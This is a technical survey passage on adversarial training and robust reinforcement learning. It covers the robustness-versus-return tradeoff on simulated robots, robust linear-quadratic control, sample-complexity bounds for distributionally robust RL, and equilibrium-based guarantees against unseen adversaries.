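Zhai and colleagues report that agents trained with the constraint coped better with changed environments and stronger adversaries in simulation, and that a policy trained in simulation flew a real quadcopter. If a policy satisfies the inequality in every state the system can reach, the damage is provably limited. The proof doesn't show that alternating training finds such a policy, or that the policy it finds is the best one.

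### What carries over to neural networks

The theorems for finite games assume that a gradient step can adjust the probability of each action separately in each state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another, and gradient dominance can fail. The return is then neither concave in the agent's weights nor convex in the adversary's. *Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* points out that in this case it may matter which player commits first. In the earlier example, a vehicle must keep away from an obstacle at 0 while an adversary controls half of its steering. If both players use deterministic networks, the agent can guarantee a distance of 0 when it commits first and 1/2 when the adversary does. Therefore no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium, and alternating training has no equilibrium to converge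 to.

A weaker aim is to find a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient of the training objective is zero but the policy may not be the best one. Even this can be infeasible when both players' problems have many local optima. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues cite a proof that solving general constrained problems of this kind with gradient methods is computationally hard. That proof concerns the hardest cases, and training a particular robot may be much easier.

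Results with image classifiers also suggest caution about the theory. Early in training, the corrected method of Latorre and colleagues improved robustness faster than the standard attack, but the standard attack still gave better results on networks with common components. Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain this.

Cycling gives RARL users a reason to save policies throughout training and test each one against attackers trained from scratch. In the pennies example with $\eta = 0.1$, the agent's worst-case reward is within 0.1 of the best possible in only about one round in eight, and the last round is no more likely than any other to be one of them.

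## Why does adversarial training often lower ordinary return?

Adversarial training can lower ordinary return for two reasons. First, the policy with the highest worst-case return may have a lower return than the best ordinary policy when there is no attack. Second, training may stop before it reaches that worst-case policy. For linear systems, researchers can calculate the first loss exactly. In a December 2025 comparison on simulated robots, most of the loss was avoidable, because another training method produced agents with higher returns both with and without an attack.

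### Attacked states in the replay buffer

The earliest attempts changed only the training data. Agents for Atari games learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps that training reuses many times. In 2017 Kos and Song, and separately Behzadan and Munir, added attacked observations to this buffer, but *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports that robustness improved only a little. Zhang and colleagues later had similar trouble. One likely reason is that the buffer keeps attacks designed for earlier versions of the agent, while the current version may have different weaknesses. If an attack alters only the stored copy of an observation, the data also contain none of the states a real attack would have led to.

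Later methods trained the agent while an adversary was acting. They brought more robustness, but often at a high price in natural return.

### A setting where robustness should cost nothing

The 2025 paper compares ordinary policy optimisation, which maximises the natural return, with adversarial policy optimisation, which maximises the return against the strongest observation adversary. Its theory assumes an intrinsic SA-MDP, where the adversary may show only observations that have the same best action as the true state. The same policy is then optimal for both objectives, so any difference in what the two methods learn must come from training.

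Let $W(\theta)$ be the worst-case return of a policy with parameters $\theta$. The paper proves that after $K$ steps of adversarial training

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla W(\theta_k)\|^2\big] \;\le\; 4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\Delta L}{K}} + \frac{2 L_{\theta\nu}^2\,\delta}{\mu}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the sampled gradient, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the best possible worst-case return and the initial worst-case return. $L$ bounds how fast the gradient of $W$ changes, and $L_{\theta\nu}$ bounds how fast the agent's gradient changes with the false observation. The first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. More training does not reduce the second term, which depends on $\delta$, the most the adversary could still gain, to first order, by changing its false observation.

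Adversarial training therefore approaches a first-order stationary policy, or the neighbourhood of one if the adversary is imperfect. The theorem does not show that this policy is bad, and it could even be the best one. Ordinary policy optimisation has the same kind of guarantee at the same rate, so the theorem alone cannot explain why adversarial training often yields lower ordinary return.

Four of the assumptions are common in optimisation theory: the sampled gradients are bounded, have bounded variance and change smoothly, and the states that the agent visits shift gradually as the policy changes. The remaining one, local strong convexity, is much more demanding. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the return that followed action $a$ in a sampled run. As a function of the false observation $\hat s$, the expression

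$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\hat Q(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid \hat s)$$

must curve upwards, with a curvature of at least $\mu$, everywhere within $\epsilon$ of the true state. The worst lie is then unique and moves gradually as the policy changes. This excludes ties like the earlier one between the left and right pushes.

Simple policies violate the assumption. Suppose the agent draws its action from a normal distribution whose mean is proportional to the observation. The logarithm of the action's probability is then a downward parabola in $\hat s$, so whenever the return is positive, the expression curves downward, not upward as the assumption requires. The false observations that make a good action least likely are at the two ends of the permitted range, and both may be equally harmful. The paper discusses ways to relax its assumptions, but the theorem as stated here does not cover this ordinary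 case.

### The loss on four simulated robots

The researchers built both methods on PPO and trained 17 agents per method on each robot. They report the median agent's return without an attack and its lowest return under six kinds of attack, including two by learned attackers. The last column shows the results for the bilevel method, which the paper proposes as a remedy.

| Robot | Ordinary: natural / worst | Adversarial: natural / worst | Bilevel: natural / worst |
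|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training raised the worst return on every robot but lowered the natural return by between 32 per cent (on Hopper) and 72 per cent (on HalfCheetah). On Ant, a four-legged robot, the strongest attack removed less than 4 per cent of the adversarially trained agent's return, but that return was already low without an attack. On HalfCheetah, if the strongest attack hits only some runs, the adversarially trained agent has a higher average return than the ordinary one only when over 74 per cent of runs are attacked. For the bilevel agent, the threshold is about 6 per cent.

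One result on Hopper also suggests that adversarial training had stopped at a poor policy. An attack guided by estimated action values raised the agent's return from 2,101 to 3,156. The agent had trained on false observations and apparently handled some of them better than true ones.

### How a strong adversary can trap the agent

According to the paper, adversarial training often lowers ordinary return because the adversary reshapes the objective. A robust policy's worst-case return is close to its ordinary return, but a fragile policy's is much lower, so fragile policies form valleys in the objective between the robust ones. Gradient training only moves uphill, so it can get stuck at a poor local optimum with a valley between it and a better policy.

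An invented problem shows how this can happen. A delivery robot can go forward or turn back. Nine runs in ten start at a depot. Turning back there ends the run with a reward of 4, and going forward leads to a bridge. The other runs start on the bridge, where going forward earns 10, turning back earns nothing, and either choice ends the run. Going forward is best in both places, so the adversary may make either place look like the other. A robot that always goes forward earns 10 under any attack.

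Suppose an untrained robot goes forward one time in ten, whatever it sees. Ordinary training teaches it to go forward on the bridge. Once it does so more than 40 per cent of the time, going forward from the depot also increases its expected return, and the robot ends up with a return of 10.

The strongest adversary blocks this route. If the robot goes forward more often on one reading than on the other, the adversary shows it the bolder reading at the depot and the more timid one on the bridge. Training then brings the two probabilities together. When both equal $t$, the return is

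$$0.9\,\big[4(1-t) + 10t^2\big] + 0.1 \times 10t \;=\; 3.6 - 2.6\,t + 9\,t^2$$

This falls as $t$ rises from 0 to about 0.14. A robot that starts at $t = 0.1$ therefore learns never to go forward and earns 3.6 with or without an attack, while one that starts at $t = 0.2$ learns the best policy.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* proves that such traps exist in a problem with two states and two actions. In that problem, a stationary policy of adversarial training is robust, but its return above the lowest possible return is less than half that of a stationary policy of ordinary training. In a simulation of a small problem, about a third of starting policies ended at a poor stationary policy. The paper also proves that removing a single policy can split the set of robust policies in two.

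Both proofs show that an example exists, but neither shows that such traps are common for large networks. The paper's drawings of the valleys are schematic. It is also uncertain whether a shared optimum exists for the robots, because the existence theorem does not cover continuous actions and the attackers in the tests can show the agent any reading within $\epsilon$ of the true one.

Another theorem in the paper links robustness to flat regions of the objective, which many researchers associate with good generalisation. It assumes that the agent's step size is at least $2/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the objective's smallest curvature in any direction. A gradient step of that size overshoots the optimum in every direction and ends at least as far from it as it began, so the theorem does not describe training that converges in the usual way.

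### Training against a less harmful lie

The bilevel method changes what the adversary wants. Instead of minimising the agent's return, the adversary picks the reading that changes the agent's action distribution most:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\pi_\theta \text{ against } \nu_\theta), \qquad \nu_\theta(s) = \arg\max_{\hat s}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

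The SA-Reg penalty of Zhang and colleagues and the bilevel method both search for the same reading. SA-Reg penalises the change in behaviour that the reading causes, whereas the bilevel method trains the agent to earn reward when it sees that reading.

In the delivery problem, this adversary swaps the two readings whenever the robot responds to them differently, even if the swap does no harm. The robot can learn to cope with a swap that never changes. It first learns to go forward on the reading it gets on the bridge, then on the other reading, which gives it the policy that earns 10 under any attack.

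The paper justifies the substitution with a theorem. If an attacker finds a reading by taking gradient steps on the return, the damage is at least proportional to the divergence the reading causes, apart from a smaller error term. Other readings may change behaviour greatly without doing harm.

In the intrinsic setting, the ordinary optimal policy is also optimal for the bilevel objective, since no permitted false reading lowers its return. But it may not be the only optimum. If some permitted reading never occurs as a true state, an agent could act well on that reading and badly on the true one. The adversary would show the false reading because it changes the agent's behaviour most, so the agent would earn the maximum return during training and fail without an attack. The full method avoids this by adding the natural return to the objective, with a user-set weight.

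The bilevel method improved on adversarial training for all four robots, even without the natural return in its objective. The natural return rose by 75 to 156 per cent, and the worst return rose by between 4 per cent (Hopper) and 209 per cent (HalfCheetah). Adding the natural return to the objective raised it further, but lowered the worst return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

The researchers also added the natural return to training against the strongest adversary. On HalfCheetah, this brought the natural return to 4,997, slightly above the bilevel method's, but the bilevel agent's worst return was almost three times as high. On Hopper and Walker2d, the bilevel agent's worst return was only 19 and 8 per cent higher, respectively.

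The paper reports that its bilevel agent has higher worst returns than SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL, although the margin on Hopper is only 4 per cent. The ranking of these baselines depends heavily on the test. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL has a worst return of 2,270 in this paper but 4,397 in the tests of Andam and colleagues, who combined it with SA-Reg and reported their best agent instead of the median one. The bilevel agent's return under the strongest attack on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 1,593.

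### A cost that remains after perfect training

In linear-quadratic control, robustness has a price even when the designer finds the best robust controller exactly. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, study the system

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t + \delta_t$$

where $w_t$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ is the adversary's disturbance. The adversary sees the noise and the state up to the present, and a budget limits the average squared size of its disturbances. To find the best controller, Lee and colleagues replace the budget by a price $c$ for each unit of squared disturbance and solve a Riccati equation. They then adjust the price by repeated halving of an interval until the adversary uses exactly its budget.

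Lee and colleagues write the control rule as $u_t = Kx_t$. Reversing the sign of $K$ gives the form used earlier for alternating training, $u_t = -Kx_t$, and does not change the formula below. Let $N(K)$ be the rule's average cost under noise alone, and let $K^*$ be the gain that minimises it. For any other gain that keeps the system stable,

$$N(K) - N(K^*) = \mathrm{Tr}\big[\Sigma_K\,(K-K^*)^\top (R_u + B^\top P^* B)\,(K-K^*)\big]$$

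Here $R_u$ is the penalty on control, $P^*$ solves the Riccati equation without an adversary, and $\Sigma_K$ is the long-run covariance of the state. If noise reaches every part of the state, the right-hand side is positive for every $K \ne K^*$, so any robust gain that differs from $K^*$ lowers ordinary return.

The table illustrates the amounts involved, using the unstable one-variable system from the discussion of alternating training. The adversary's penalty in that system corresponds to $c = 92.2$ in the present notation. The table assumes noise of variance 1 and uses the earlier form $u_t = -Kx_t$, so the gains are negative because $B = -0.45$. The last column gives the largest total cost an adversary can impose per unit of squared disturbance, starting from rest and with no noise.

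| Price $c$ | Gain $K$ | Cost under noise alone | Largest cost per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | −5.20 | 32.2 | 68.3 |
| 92.2 | −5.50 | 32.9 | 52.2 |
| 50 | −5.77 | 34.7 | 42.7 |
| Limit as $c$ falls to 37 | −6.00 | 37.0 | 37.0 |

When the penalty on the adversary is 92.2, the controller loses about 2 per cent of its ordinary performance, but its worst response is almost a quarter smaller. The most robust controller loses 15 per cent. If the penalty is below 37, the adversary can cause unlimited loss whatever the agent does.

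Lee and colleagues also bound the loss in ordinary performance for larger systems. The loss is at most of order $\sigma_w^2/(c^2 \nu)$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\nu$ measures how well the controls can move the state in the direction where they have least effect. It is at least of order $\sigma_w^2\eta^2/c^2$, where $\eta$ measures how much disturbances build up in the most exposed direction under the ordinary controller. The loss is therefore small when the controls work well in every direction, and large when the ordinary controller lets disturbances build up.

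### Telling the two costs apart

Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest natural return, $\pi^*_{\mathrm{rob}}$ the policy with the highest worst-case return, and $\pi$ the policy that training produces. The loss of natural return is then

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi^*_{\mathrm{rob}})\big] + \big[J(\pi^*_{\mathrm{rob}}) - J(\pi)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss of return built into the problem, and the second is the loss from imperfect training. In the linear-quadratic problem, solving the equations exactly makes the second bracket zero. In the intrinsic SA-MDP, the first is zero because the two best policies are the same. The choice between the cliff and inland paths has a built-in loss of 3 points out of 10, because the robust agent takes the inland path when an adversary controls 10 per cent of the actions.

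Nobody knows the best robust policy for a simulated robot, so neither bracket can be calculated. But if a second agent gets a higher return than the first both with and without an attack, the first agent didn't need to lose as much return as it did to be as robust as it was. On HalfCheetah, adversarial training lowered the natural return by 3,636 points, and the bilevel agent recovered 94 per cent of that loss while also raising the worst return. Most of the loss was therefore unnecessary for the robustness that adversarial training achieved. The policy with the highest worst-case return might still have a low natural return.

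Ordinary training is also imperfect, so adversarial training sometimes produces a higher natural return. This happened with the bilevel agent on Hopper and with RARL on most of its tasks.

### Choosing the adversary's strength

A stronger adversary can raise both costs. It may require a more cautious policy, and it may leave the agent too little reward to learn from. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues therefore vary the adversary's strength from one situation to the next. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be, as before, the best achievable return with no attack, and let $Q^*_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)$ be the best achievable under the strongest attack. An attack $\xi$ is permitted if some policy adapted to it can still earn

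$$Q^*_{\xi}(s,a) \;\ge\; Q^*_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a) + \phi\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q^*_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is a fraction that the user chooses. If the two returns are 100 and 20, then $\phi = 0.6$ leaves at least 68 within reach.

The rule permits only weak attacks where even a small disturbance can make the task impossible, such as on a narrow bridge that the agent has to cross, and permits strong attacks in open areas where the agent can recover. In a grid world with a large uncertainty set, the exact worst-case policy avoided the path to the goal. No neural network or gradient training was involved, so the loss of return came from the worst-case objective itself. With $\phi = 0.3$, the agent reached the goal.

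The fraction $\phi$ also determines when the agent prefers a safer route. If the attack lowers each route's value to its permitted minimum, the agent takes the safer route when that route's advantage under attack exceeds $\phi/(1-\phi)$ times its disadvantage without an attack. For the cliff and inland paths, the advantage is 1.56 and the disadvantage is 3, so the agent takes the inland path only if $\phi$ is below about 0.34. If the uncertainty set is so large that the strongest attack removes all reward everywhere, the ordinary optimal policy stays optimal for any $\phi$ above zero. The agent may then learn to recover from disturbances, but it has no reason to choose a safer route.

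The rule depends on optimal policies, which are unknown in large problems. In practice, the method uses a lagging copy of the agent instead and trains a network to estimate the copy's return at each attack strength. At every step, it tries 40 strengths and finds the largest one the estimate allows. It then draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value but occasionally above it, so the network also learns how stronger attacks affect return.

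Schott and colleagues tested the method on HalfCheetah by further training an agent that could already run. Agents trained with a fixed attack strength did well near that strength but worse at others. Agents trained with strengths drawn uniformly at random were robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with $\phi = 0.6$ earned more than these agents at every attack strength tested and kept a higher natural return. The experiment used only one robot, three random seeds and attacks on observations. The main attack followed the gradient of estimated action values, so an attacker trained to plan ahead might find larger weaknesses.

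### Robot controllers trained on fixed data

Adversarial training can also reduce performance when no game is involved. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) tested a wheeled robot that follows a person and obeys hand gestures. Its controllers learned from labelled images and laser scans, without reinforcement learning, so their mistakes during training did not affect the data they learned from, unlike a reinforcement learning agent's mistakes.

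Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of a robot's gesture-recognition network on new, undisturbed images from 98.4 to 71.9 per cent. The training used changes of up to two steps on the 256-step colour scale, which are too small for a person to notice. In seven test scenarios, the network made 18 mistakes that changed what the robot did, compared with 2 after ordinary training. When it was trained against changes of only one step, its accuracy was 92.8 per cent and it again made 2 such mistakes.

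The second network steered the robot by laser scans. Lechner and colleagues trained it never to drive forward when an object was within 20 centimetres ahead, and enforced the rule with guaranteed limits on its output. Higher safety levels applied the rule to more kinds of scan.

| Safety level | Accuracy on training scans | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
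| 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At levels 1 and 2 the network still fitted its training scans, so the drop in performance came from poorer generalisation. At level 3 it could no longer fit the training scans either. The ordinary network completed every scenario, but a deliberate attack could make it drive towards a large object 10 centimetres away. The safer networks were immune to that attack.

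Lechner and colleagues classify errors as transient if they affect isolated inputs, systematic if they occur everywhere, and conditional if they are confined to a region. They prove that, under their assumptions, the expected error is at least as high outside the protected region as inside it. The theorem does not compare this error with that of ordinary training, but the tests do. At levels 1 and 2, the robot failed only while driving forward, close to the situations the rule covered, whereas the gesture network made mistakes across all the scenarios.

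A year later, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Henzinger, 2022) reported on newer training methods for driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. These methods slightly improved the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy, but the loss in accuracy was still about ten times the gain in robustness.

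## How much data does a robustness guarantee need?

Learning a robust policy can take less data than learning an ordinary one, or far more, depending on how the uncertainty set limits the adversary. If the agent learns only by acting in its training environment, it may never collect enough data, because the worst-case dynamics can lead to states the agent never visits in training. These results are mostly proved for algorithms that solve the adversary's problem directly, not for neural adversaries trained by gradient steps.

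The sample complexity of a robust policy is the number of observed transitions an algorithm needs in order to produce, with high probability, a policy $\hat\pi$ with

$$V^*_{\mathrm{wc}}(s) - V^{\hat\pi}_{\mathrm{wc}}(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every state } s$$

Here $V^{\hat\pi}_{\mathrm{wc}}(s)$ is the policy's return from $s$ under the worst dynamics in the uncertainty set, and $V^*_{\mathrm{wc}}(s)$ is the highest such return any policy can achieve. All the data come from the training environment, which lies at the centre of the set.

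### Sampling from a simulator

The easiest case is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the user asks about. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, sample every state-action pair equally often, take the observed frequencies as an estimate of the transition probabilities $P_0$, and solve the robust Bellman equation for that estimate. Their sets contain, separately for each pair, every distribution $P$ within a distance $\sigma$ of $P_0$. The distance is either total variation or the $\chi^2$ divergence,

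$$\sum_{s'} \frac{\big(P(s') - P_0(s')\big)^2}{P_0(s')}$$

The table shows how many transitions are enough with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column is for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$.

| Goal | Transitions in total | Transitions per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2}$ | 1 million |
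| Robust policy, total variation, $\sigma = 0.1$ | $\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\,\sigma\}\,\epsilon^2}$ | 100,000 |
| Robust policy, $\chi^2$, $\sigma = 1$ | $\frac{SA(1+\sigma)}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$ | 200 million |

Shi and colleagues prove matching lower bounds for total variation at almost every $\sigma$, and for $\chi^2$ when $\sigma$ is near 1, so no algorithm could need much less data in those cases. The requirement for other $\chi^2$ sets is less certain. At $\sigma = 10$, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about 16,000, and the amount of data that ordinary reinforcement learning needs lies between them.

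### Why the shape of the set matters

A total variation adversary with $\sigma = 0.1$ can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, wherever the agent is. This brings the values of good and bad states closer together. If $D$ is the difference between the highest and lowest worst-case values, then $D \le 1 + \gamma(1-\sigma)D$, and so

$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\sigma)}$$

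With $\gamma = 0.99$ this is about 9.2, compared with 100 when there is no adversary. An error in the estimated probabilities does less harm when the states involved have similar values.

The saving depends on measuring $\epsilon$ as an absolute amount of return. An error of 1 is 1 per cent of a range of 100 but 11 per cent of a range of 9.2. If $\epsilon$ is instead a fixed fraction of the range, the robust policy in this example needs roughly ten times as much data as the ordinary one.

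A $\chi^2$ adversary can multiply small probabilities. It can raise the probability $p$ of an accident to

$$p + \sqrt{\sigma\, p(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$ this is about 0.11, the same as under the total variation adversary. But the total variation adversary adds 0.1 whatever $p$ is, so an error in the estimate of $p$ stays the same size. The $\chi^2$ formula magnifies a small error almost sixfold. Halving an error takes four times the data, so reaching the same accuracy as under total variation takes about 35 times as many samples, or about 2,600 times as many for an accident with a probability of 0.0001.

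### Learning from a fixed dataset

A fixed dataset may contain very few examples of some actions. The simulator bounds of Shi and colleagues also hold for such a dataset, with $1/\mu$ in place of $SA$, if every state-action pair makes up at least a share $\mu$ of the data. If the rarest pair accounts for a millionth of the transitions, the bounds require as much data as they would for a simulator with a million pairs.

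*Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relaxes this condition by requiring the data to cover only what the best robust policy encounters under the dynamics in the set. The algorithm plans for the worst case over both the permitted dynamics and the estimates that are plausible given the data. For total variation sets and runs of $H$ steps, its bound on the data needed is of order $C H^4 S^2 A/\epsilon^2$, where $C$ grows as coverage gets worse.

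### States that training never shows

An agent that learns by acting can choose its own data, but only from states it can reach in the training environment. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, use a two-state example to show that this can make robust learning impossible. Each run has three steps and starts in a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step and, in training, always leads back to itself. The other state gives no reward. Suppose one action there returns the agent to the good state with probability 0.9 and the other does so with probability 0.2, and the agent doesn't know which is which.

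A total variation adversary with $\sigma = 0.1$ can push the agent into the bad state, so the wrong choice there lowers the worst-case return from 2.79 to 2.72. The agent never visits that state in training, so it can only guess, however many runs it completes. With a simulator, the user could query the bad state directly. Lu and colleagues add that the problem remains if training reaches the bad state with a probability as small as $2^{-H}$, because the agent would need exponentially many runs.

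They remove the obstacle by assuming that some state has a worst-case return of zero even under the best policy. A robot that falls, cannot get up and earns nothing from then on satisfies the assumption. The adversary does most damage by moving probability to that state, and the agent has nothing to learn there. For values $V$ whose minimum is zero,

$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,P_0) \le \sigma} \mathbb{E}_P[V] \;=\; (1-\sigma) \min_{P \le P_0/(1-\sigma)} \mathbb{E}_P[V]$$

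and the distributions on the right give no probability to states that $P_0$ never reaches. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues gives a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. It needs about $\min\{H, 1/\sigma\}\,H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ runs, which at $\sigma = 0$ matches the best possible result for ordinary online learning.

A designer can make the assumption true by adding an imaginary failure state to the model. In the two-state example, the adversary would then use its 10 per cent to end all reward, and the agent could guarantee 2.71 without knowing anything about the bad state. That is close to the best policy's 2.79, but in longer runs the harsher adversary could make the agent much too cautious.

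*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) measures the obstacle rather than assuming it doesn't exist. Its supremal visitation ratio describes how much more often the worst-case dynamics visit a state than the training dynamics do. The ratio is infinite in the two-state example. The paper proves that efficient online learning requires a moderate ratio, and that its algorithms have the optimal dependence on it.

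### Robust games and large state spaces

In a robust Markov game, the agent faces an opponent as well as uncertain dynamics. Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the dynamics send the players to any state with probability $\sigma$. With a simulator, their algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of a robust Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game after about

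$$\frac{H^3 S\,(A_1 + A_2)}{\epsilon^2}\,\min\Big\{H, \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big\}$$

transitions, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the numbers of actions. They also prove that this is essentially optimal. An earlier bound contained the product of $A_1$ and $A_2$, which for 50 actions each is 2,500 instead of 100.

Lu and colleagues extend their online method to an agent that controls only its own side of the game. Its regret, which is its total shortfall from the game's robust value, grows only as the square root of the number of runs. Low regret does not make the agent robust, because regret depends on the opponents the agent happened to meet. In matching pennies, an agent that always plays heads against an opponent who tosses a coin earns 0 on average, which is the value of the game, so its regret is zero. But an opponent who always played tails would beat it every time. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward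 Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, likewise caution that their regret bound does not certify a Nash equilibrium.

Zhou and Wei study games with too many states to list, where the algorithm must estimate values from features of the state. Their guarantees for general classes of functions depend on several assumptions, but they fully prove them for tables, linear functions and some kernel methods. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) covers linear functions in games that need not be zero-sum, using a weaker kind of equilibrium in which the players may coordinate.

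For a single agent, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) bounds regret in terms of a robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of distinct errors in the estimated worst-case values that the data so far can fail to reveal. The paper does not assume that the data cover the relevant states. But its bound cannot contradict the two-state example, so it must exclude that case in some other way, for instance through the choice of uncertainty set.

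*Double Pessimism* also has a bound for neural networks, but it requires at least on the order of $n^4$ hidden units for $n$ data points, or about a trillion units for a thousand transitions. A network that wide behaves almost like a linear function of its weights, which makes the proof possible.

### Why robust classifiers can need more data

Training a robust image classifier can provably require more examples than training a standard one. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) cites a result by Schmidt and colleagues for a particular distribution with $d$ input coordinates. If an adversary may shift every coordinate slightly, the number of training examples needed grows by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, regardless of which classifier is used. For an image with 10,000 pixels, that factor is about 100.

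The argument uses two classes of pictures whose average pixel values differ only slightly. A few labelled pictures give the learner a weak clue about how each pixel differs between the classes, and thousands of these clues together are enough to classify an ordinary picture. The adversary cancels each clue by shifting the pixel towards the other class by the same amount. As long as the clues are smaller than the permitted shift, the altered picture looks equally likely to come from either class, so the learner needs enough data to make the clues larger than the shift.

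An adversary that falsifies observations can cancel clues in this way. This cannot happen in the robust MDPs above, because the adversary changes the transitions but the agent still sees its true state. The classifier result applies directly to a one-step task where the observation is a picture and the action is a guess at its label. However, the argument needs a fixed distribution of test inputs, which a task with many steps does not provide.

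Robust classifiers don't always need more data. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* also cites a proof that the VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, doesn't grow in the presence of an adversary for classifiers that divide the inputs by a flat boundary. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) proves an upper bound on the data needed that grows roughly as $k\log k$ when the adversary has $k$ possible corruptions per input. The survey *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (2020) describes a result by Min and colleagues in which more training data increases the error against a strong enough adversary.

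### Adversaries trained by gradient steps

Unlike RARL, which relies on a second neural network whose disturbances may be far from the worst case, the robust MDP algorithms above do not train an adversary. For a total variation set, Shi and colleagues replace the search over all permitted distributions with a search over a single number, a problem that a computer can solve almost exactly.

The theorem of Shi and colleagues holds for any planning method that gets close enough to the best robust policy in the estimated model. Adversarial training inside that model could in principle meet this condition and so have the same guarantee, but the permitted error is tiny. For a final guarantee of $\epsilon = 1$, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100,000 samples per state-action pair, it is about a billionth of a unit of return, ignoring constants and logarithms.

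Daskalakis and colleagues calculated how many samples gradient-trained players need in finite games, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues did the same for linear-quadratic control. Neither result extends to neural networks.

*A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains deep agents adversarially and gives a generalisation bound. The bound relates the return over all environments to the return on the training environments, and depends on the probability $M$ that a randomly drawn environment was in the training set. It is tight at $M = 1$. If friction can take any value in an interval and training uses a finite list of values, then $M = 0$, and the training return alone gives no information about the return at other values. The bound also holds for any policy, so it doesn't show that training against an adversary helps.

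Some theorems for supervised learning do follow the gradient steps themselves. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) compares two training runs whose datasets differ in one example. For convex losses, the resulting parameters differ by an amount of order

$$\eta\,\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{L\,\alpha\,T}{n}$$

after $T$ steps of size $\alpha$ on $n$ examples, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes and $\eta$ grows with the strength of the attack. The smaller this difference, the better the performance on new data. More examples reduce only the second term, so a strong attack can spoil generalisation even with plentiful data. In reinforcement learning, the comparison already breaks down after the first update. Changing one transition changes the policy and the adversary, which then collect different data, so the two runs no longer differ in a single example.

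## Does robustness extend to adversaries not met in training?

An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy of a zero-sum game earns at least the game's value against every opponent the game allows, including opponents it has never met. Trained agents usually fall short of equilibrium, and new opponents have beaten simulated robots, superhuman Go programs and language models that withstood the adversaries they trained with. Even an equilibrium strategy gives no guarantee against a disturbance the designer left out of the game.

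### The equilibrium guarantee and exploitability

Let $N$ be the set of adversaries that the game allows, and let $v = \max_\pi \min_{\nu \in N} J(\pi,\nu)$ be its value. If $\pi^*$ is the agent's half of a Nash equilibrium, then $J(\pi^*,\nu) \ge v$ for every $\nu$ in $N$. This follows from the definition of an equilibrium, so it makes no difference how the agent trained. The exploitability of any other policy is the amount by which its worst-case return falls short of the value:

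$$e(\pi) = v - \min_{\nu \in N} J(\pi,\nu)$$

A policy with an exploitability of 0.5 earns at least $v - 0.5$ against everyone in $N$.

Suppose a courier takes either a main road or a side road, and an adversary blocks one of them without knowing which one the courier chose. The courier earns 6 for getting through on the main road, 3 for getting through on the side road, and nothing if the chosen road is blocked.

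| Probability of taking the main road | Return if the main road is blocked | Return if the side road is blocked | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

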